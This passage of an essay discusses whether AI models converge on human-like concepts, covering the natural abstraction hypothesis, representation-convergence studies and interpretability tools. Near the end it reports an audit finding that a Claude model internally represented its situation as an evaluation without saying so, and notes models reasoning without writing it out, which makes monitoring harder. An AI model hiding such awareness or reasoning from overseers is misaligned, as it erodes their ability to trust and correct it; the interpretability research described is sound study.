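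Olah expects models to become harder to read, then easier, then harder again as they get stronger. The simplest models, such as linear regression, are easy to read because each coefficient shows how much one input matters. Somewhat stronger models are harder to read because, in Olah's view, they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. Models with more capacity have clearer concepts, and Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to read than the older AlexNet. Olah expects readability to fall again beyond the human level, as models use alien concepts. Hubinger suspects that this last decline only reflects the limits of an unaided human reader, and that a reader with AI assistance might keep up.

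The last part of the curve is a conjecture about models that did not exist in 2019. It would make sense if human concepts suited only learners about as capable as humans. A rival hypothesis is that these concepts suit the world itself, in which case a far more capable learner might use them too.

### Summaries that matter far away

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The hypothesis is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system, that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and that a wide variety of learners will arrive at approximately the same concepts.

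In symbols, let X be the detailed state of a system, f(X) a summary of it, and Y anything far away. The summary is good enough if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

so that someone who knows the summary gains nothing for predicting Y by learning the rest of X. A gear contains a huge number of vibrating atoms, but only its angle of rotation matters to the rest of the gearbox. Billions of things could conceivably affect the speed of a sled, from the wetness of the snow to the phase of the moon, yet controlling perhaps a dozen of them gives a consistent speed.

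*Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a set of Topos Institute slides on the hypothesis, includes an example that lists the strengths of the separate patterns in a covariance matrix, which records how variables change together. The three strongest have values of 598,000, 121 and 0.19, a drop so steep that a single number captures almost all of the relationship.

Wentworth's main explanation for such summaries is chaos. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, so describing their positions and velocities takes about 1.5 × 10^23 numbers. Collisions quickly amplify any uncertainty about these numbers, until the only useful information left is what the collisions conserve. For a sealed box of perfectly elastic balls, this is the energy, the number of balls and the volume, which are the quantities in the ideal gas law.

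This argument also applies to a learner with unlimited compute. In the doubling map, 20 known digits allowed forecasts for only 20 steps, and a faster computer did not help. Errors grow much faster in air, where each collision magnifies a small error in a molecule's path by a factor of a few hundred, and a molecule collides several billion times a second. Even if we knew every position and velocity to 100 decimal places, we could follow individual molecules for only about a hundred-millionth of a second. Because the learner has limited data about the starting state, its long-range forecasts must depend on a few coarse quantities.

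But the argument doesn't show that these quantities are the ones people have words for. The argument also depends on what counts as far away. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether a gear tooth will crack needs details of the metal that make no difference to the rest of the gearbox.

### A game with 36 pixels

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that learners converge on the same concepts almost entirely because the learners are alike. A learner with a black-and-white camera, for example, will not form the concept "blue". The post's main example is a game on a six-by-six grid of pixels, each of which starts black or white at random. The player moves a cursor around the grid and can flip the pixel under it. After a million steps, the player gets a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half.

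A program can play perfectly with a lookup table that lists whether to flip the pixel or move on for each of the 36 pixels in each of its two possible colours. That makes 72 entries, none of which refers to the top half. A shorter program uses the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". It checks which half the cursor is in and applies the rule for that half. We would expect training to produce the shorter program if it penalised length, but without that penalty we might get the table.

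Both programs score perfectly, and the only drawback the post gives for the table is that it takes a lot of memory. The post adds that a learner able to model every detail of the world could do without abstractions. On this account, a learner forms the concept because its resources are limited, and a large enough machine would not need it.

We can test this by limiting the learner's training examples instead of its memory. Suppose a teacher reveals the correct colours of 12 pixels, six in each half, and the learner has to colour the other 24. A learner that gives equal weight to all 2^24 ways of colouring them has to guess, as in the no-free-lunch examples. It will get about 12 right, so scarce data alone do not lead a learner to the concept "top half".

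The result changes if the learner has a simplicity prior. A table of correct colours takes 36 bits, one per pixel. A rule that divides the board with a straight line takes about 5 bits: one for the line's direction, three for its position and one for the side that is black. Suppose the 12 revealed pixels exclude every line except the one across the middle. The correct rule has a weight of 2^−5. The 2^24 tables that fit the revealed pixels each have a weight of 2^−36, which gives them a combined weight of 2^−12, so the rule outweighs them by 128 to 1. The learner is more than 99% confident that an unseen pixel in the top half should be black.

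This learner has unlimited memory but still needs the concept "top half" to predict the pixels it has not seen from those it has. Once the teacher has revealed all 36 colours, the table and the rule give the same answers, so the concept no longer improves the learner's play. The post is right about a learner in that position, but no learner with finite data will have a complete table of the world, because even a black-and-white picture of 1,000 pixels can take 2^1,000 forms.

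### Concepts that depend on goals

The post then changes the scoring for a second player, who gets a point for each black pixel in the central four-by-four square and each white pixel on the rim around it. With the same board, senses and penalty on long programs, this player should form the concepts "middle square" and "outer rim" and have no use for "top half".

This is a fair objection to the claim that all learners converge, but the game is a poor test of whether the physical world favours certain concepts. The pixels start at random and do not affect one another, so a summary of one part of the board does not help predict distant parts. The concepts come entirely from the scoring. A commenter adds that if both players shared a board, each would have to predict the other's moves, and so would have reason to learn the other's concepts too.

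A comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* explains that the best way to compress data depends on what you want from the data only when you have to discard some of it. In the pixel game, a player that can store only one distinction has to choose whether to separate top from bottom or middle from rim. A player with room for both can divide the board into four regions, of 8, 8, 10 and 10 pixels, and combine them to recover either distinction.

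Solomonoff induction has no goals, and it has to predict every bit it observes. More memory should therefore make a predictor's concepts depend less on any particular purpose. People have small memories and particular needs, so some human concepts may be missing from such a predictor's basic vocabulary, even if it could construct them. The commenter who made the point about compression finds it more plausible that a learner could recover "tree" from the world alone than "justice", because our ideas of justice depend on social instincts that evolved over a long and accidental history.

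### Cheaper in computing, data or both

A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* accepts that a narrow or weak learner may use only some of the natural concepts, but argues that learners capable at a wide range of tasks do not need similar goals or constraints to converge. The commenter says that a failure to converge under different goals and constraints would be a standard way to refute the hypothesis. Senses also matter less as capability grows. For example, people cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but they developed concepts of both when those concepts became useful.

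According to a later reply in the same discussion, a learner could avoid natural concepts, but it might then need exponentially more computing, for example to simulate everything at the quantum level, or exponentially more training data, or both. Reasoning that is both efficient and correct would use the natural concepts.

The part of this argument about computation does not apply to a learner with unlimited compute. It could run the quantum simulation, and a short program for basic physical laws would not need exponentially many observations to gain weight. But the learner would not know the starting state, so it would have to average over all the microscopic arrangements that fit its observations.

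The learner's forecasts would then be coarse even if its program modeled individual particles. When predicting next week's shade, for example, it would treat countless arrangements of atoms alike because they all amount to the same tree. Someone could find the concept "tree" by studying the forecasts alone, but might find only particles and their laws in the program. The program would then be a poor tool for studying the world in human terms.

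The way people learn words gives some support to the data half of the argument. In the discussion below *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth points out that people can work out what someone else means by a word without an enormous number of examples. Suppose there are 1,000 objects and a word could refer to any set of them, which makes 2^1,000 possible meanings. Each labelled example eliminates half, so the listener would need labels for all 1,000 objects to identify the meaning. Ten labelled examples can distinguish at most 1,024 meanings, so a listener who succeeds with ten must have started with a short list of likely ones.

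Wentworth concludes that the list comes from natural concepts. But two people also have very similar brains, which could give them the same list whatever the world was like. The calculation shows that fast learners, like the unbounded learner, need a strong prior, but it doesn't show where people got theirs.

People with similar brains can also develop concepts that are hard to translate. A commenter describes how traditional Polynesian navigators imagine a third island when sailing between two others, and track its position against the stars. Some anthropologists took this third island for an emergency refuge, although it may not exist. The navigators found Western bird's-eye maps very hard to understand. Both methods get a boat to its destination. Another commenter therefore separates a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that good summaries exist, from a "unique abstraction hypothesis", that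 each subject has only one natural set of them. The navigators are evidence against uniqueness, but much weaker evidence against the idea that a capable learner could understand both methods, since anthropologists eventually did.

### As alien as quantum field theory

Yudkowsky, who wrote the passage about the falling apple, worries that a very capable AI might think in terms as foreign to us as quantum field theory. That theory describes the world as fields that fill all of space, with particles as disturbances in them, and its basic terms include nothing like a tree or a person. If an AI's concepts were that different, people could not simply look inside it for "tree", or for anything else they cared about.

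In a 2024 post, My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky, Wentworth attributes much of their disagreement to one assumption, that natural abstraction works well enough for a capable AI to have recognisable versions of many human concepts. Wentworth thinks this assumption probably holds, but would share much of Yudkowsky's pessimism about controlling AI if it failed.

A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* notes that Yudkowsky appears to reject the hypothesis in one place and partly accept it in another. In a reply to Wentworth, Yudkowsky expected some overlap between human concepts and those an AI uses purely to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised if the AI had thoughts about electrons. He expected a greater mismatch in concepts about possible actions, and the greatest in concepts that involve the AI's own workings.

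This narrows the disagreement considerably for a microscope, which only predicts. It also makes the choice of example matter. A short description of physics includes electrons but not trees, so a learner with unlimited compute has a reason to represent electrons. The reason to represent trees is that predicting without them takes far more compute. Any machine that people can build will be far too slow to simulate a forest from quantum fields, so it will need some coarser description of trees, though not necessarily ours.

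### With 100,000 times more data

The amount of data a learner has limits how finely it can distinguish possibilities. Suppose a machine has 100,000 times as many relevant observations as a person. As with the coin's bias, the error in an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the machine can measure a quantity about 316 times more finely, which adds about 8.3 binary digits of precision.

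If a person can tell two kinds of snow apart only when their average densities differ by at least 10%, the machine could tell them apart at a difference 316 times smaller, or about 0.03%. For a concept that depends on three independent quantities, the machine could distinguish about 32 million (316³) times as many combinations as a person could. It could therefore distinguish far more kinds of snow than any human language has names for.

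This rule applies only to quantities that every observation helps to measure. If the additional data describe 100,000 times as many people but include no more about each one, the machine can form a much more precise concept of the average person. Its concept of any particular person could stay about as vague as before, because it has no more direct evidence about them.

No finite record can determine a continuous quantity to every digit, so some coarseness is unavoidable. But the calculation gives no reason for a learner to stop at the human level of precision. With another 100,000-fold increase in data, the machine could again measure 316 times more finely.

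Finer concepts could still be easy to translate if they only subdivide ours. In discussing his hypothesis, Wentworth claims that natural concepts are approximately discrete. One group might have a single notion of snow and another seventeen, but two people's notions would not differ by an arbitrarily small amount. If so, a person could recover "snow" by merging the machine's finer kinds. In the pixel game, anyone who knows which row each pixel is in can recover "top half" by merging three rows. Knowing only whether a pixel is in the "middle square" isn't enough, because that square has eight pixels in each half. The square-root rule limits the number of distinctions a learner can make, but it doesn't determine whether they subdivide human concepts or cut across them.

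### Do networks come to agree?

Researchers can at least check whether existing networks converge. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation of that input. The individual numbers don't correspond directly across networks, so researchers compare relations, such as whether a photo of a dog and a photo of a wolf have similar representations in both networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some networks process images and others process text.

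Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two flaws in the evidence that networks represent things more similarly as they get larger. First, when representations contain many numbers relative to the sample size, some standard measures score networks as similar even if they have nothing in common. Larger networks have longer representations, so they appear more alike. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers to compare, while two with 10 layers each have only 100, so the larger networks are more likely to produce a high score by chance.

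To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the data so that each image no longer went with its own caption, and recalculated the score each time. Any similarity that remains after shuffling is due to chance. They took a cutoff that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed and rescaled the real score so that the cutoff became 0 and perfect similarity stayed at 1. With a cutoff of 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. When the original analysis picked the best pair of layers, they also picked the best pair for each shuffle.

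This method was tested on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with text. One common measure, linear CKA, compares the overall pattern of similarities across all the inputs. Before the correction, its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. The correction reduced this to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size.

The correction had much less effect on a measure of shared neighbours, whose correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. For each input, this measure finds the ten other inputs with the most similar representations in each network and counts how many appear on both lists. Unrelated networks would share only about 1% of these neighbours by chance.

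The networks agreed on which inputs were close together but not on the distances between them, even among near neighbours. For example, three points on a line at 0, 1 and 3 have the same nearest neighbours as points at 0, 1 and 100. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that survived work at a smaller scale than the others and also compare relations instead of distances. The disagreement about short distances suggests that scale is not the whole explanation.

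Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, offer a framework for the conflicting results. Researchers have tested whether networks share neighbourhoods, distances or spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with a minimal set of links. Two networks that agree on every distance must also agree on neighbourhoods, but they can share neighbourhoods without agreeing on distances. Shi and colleagues also conclude that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement appear reliably across independently trained models. *Abstractions are not Natural* would partly predict this, since it attributes convergence to similarities between the learners.

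Shared neighbourhoods are good evidence that different networks group things in similar ways, but weaker evidence that the world alone determines those groups. People wrote the language models' training text, and a model needs human concepts to predict what people write, whether or not those concepts match divisions in nature. Some of the vision models learned from images without captions, which makes their agreement with language models stronger evidence, but people still chose what to photograph.

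Comparing models with brains would test the link to human concepts more directly. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if the Platonic hypothesis holds and brains share the same ideal representation, larger models should match brain recordings better, as should models trained on more tasks or on both images and text. Even a steady improvement would not settle Olah's prediction, which concerns what happens after models pass the human level.

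### Reading concepts out of current models

Recent work has challenged the usual explanation for the middle of Olah's curve. Many researchers believed that networks with too few neurons use the same neurons for unrelated concepts, an idea called superposition. For example, a famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share to between 99% and 100%, without a larger network or different training data.

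If Cammarata is right, design problems caused much of the confusion researchers had blamed on a shortage of neurons. Cammarata also reports that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In discussing Goodfire's work, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a test in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. This suggests a model uses relatively few of its neurons at a time. As testingthewaters notes, nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the methods work on those laboratories' unpublished architectures.

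Other methods translate a model's internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a language model to describe the original's internal activity in text, and another to reconstruct the activity from that text alone. During an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as an evaluation but its output did not mention this. Independent methods supported these findings.

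This method could also help detect alien concepts. If ordinary language could not express what a model represents, the second copy should fail to reconstruct part of the activity. But successful reconstruction would not prove that the concepts are human. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful explanations, so the two copies could in principle use familiar words as a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, which is some evidence that the words keep their usual meanings.

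A related tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar internal states and discards the groups that give poor readings. It identifies the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. Because it outputs tokens, it is best suited to concepts that already have words.

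*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and now gives more weight to research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving practical. The team already uses tools that do this in monitoring, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

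These changes are evidence that complete explanations are hard to obtain, not that the concepts are alien. A program made entirely of familiar concepts can still be too long for anyone to understand as a whole, like Olah's example of code the size of the Linux kernel. But stronger models also put less of their reasoning into words. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers increasingly have to look for its concepts in its internal activity.
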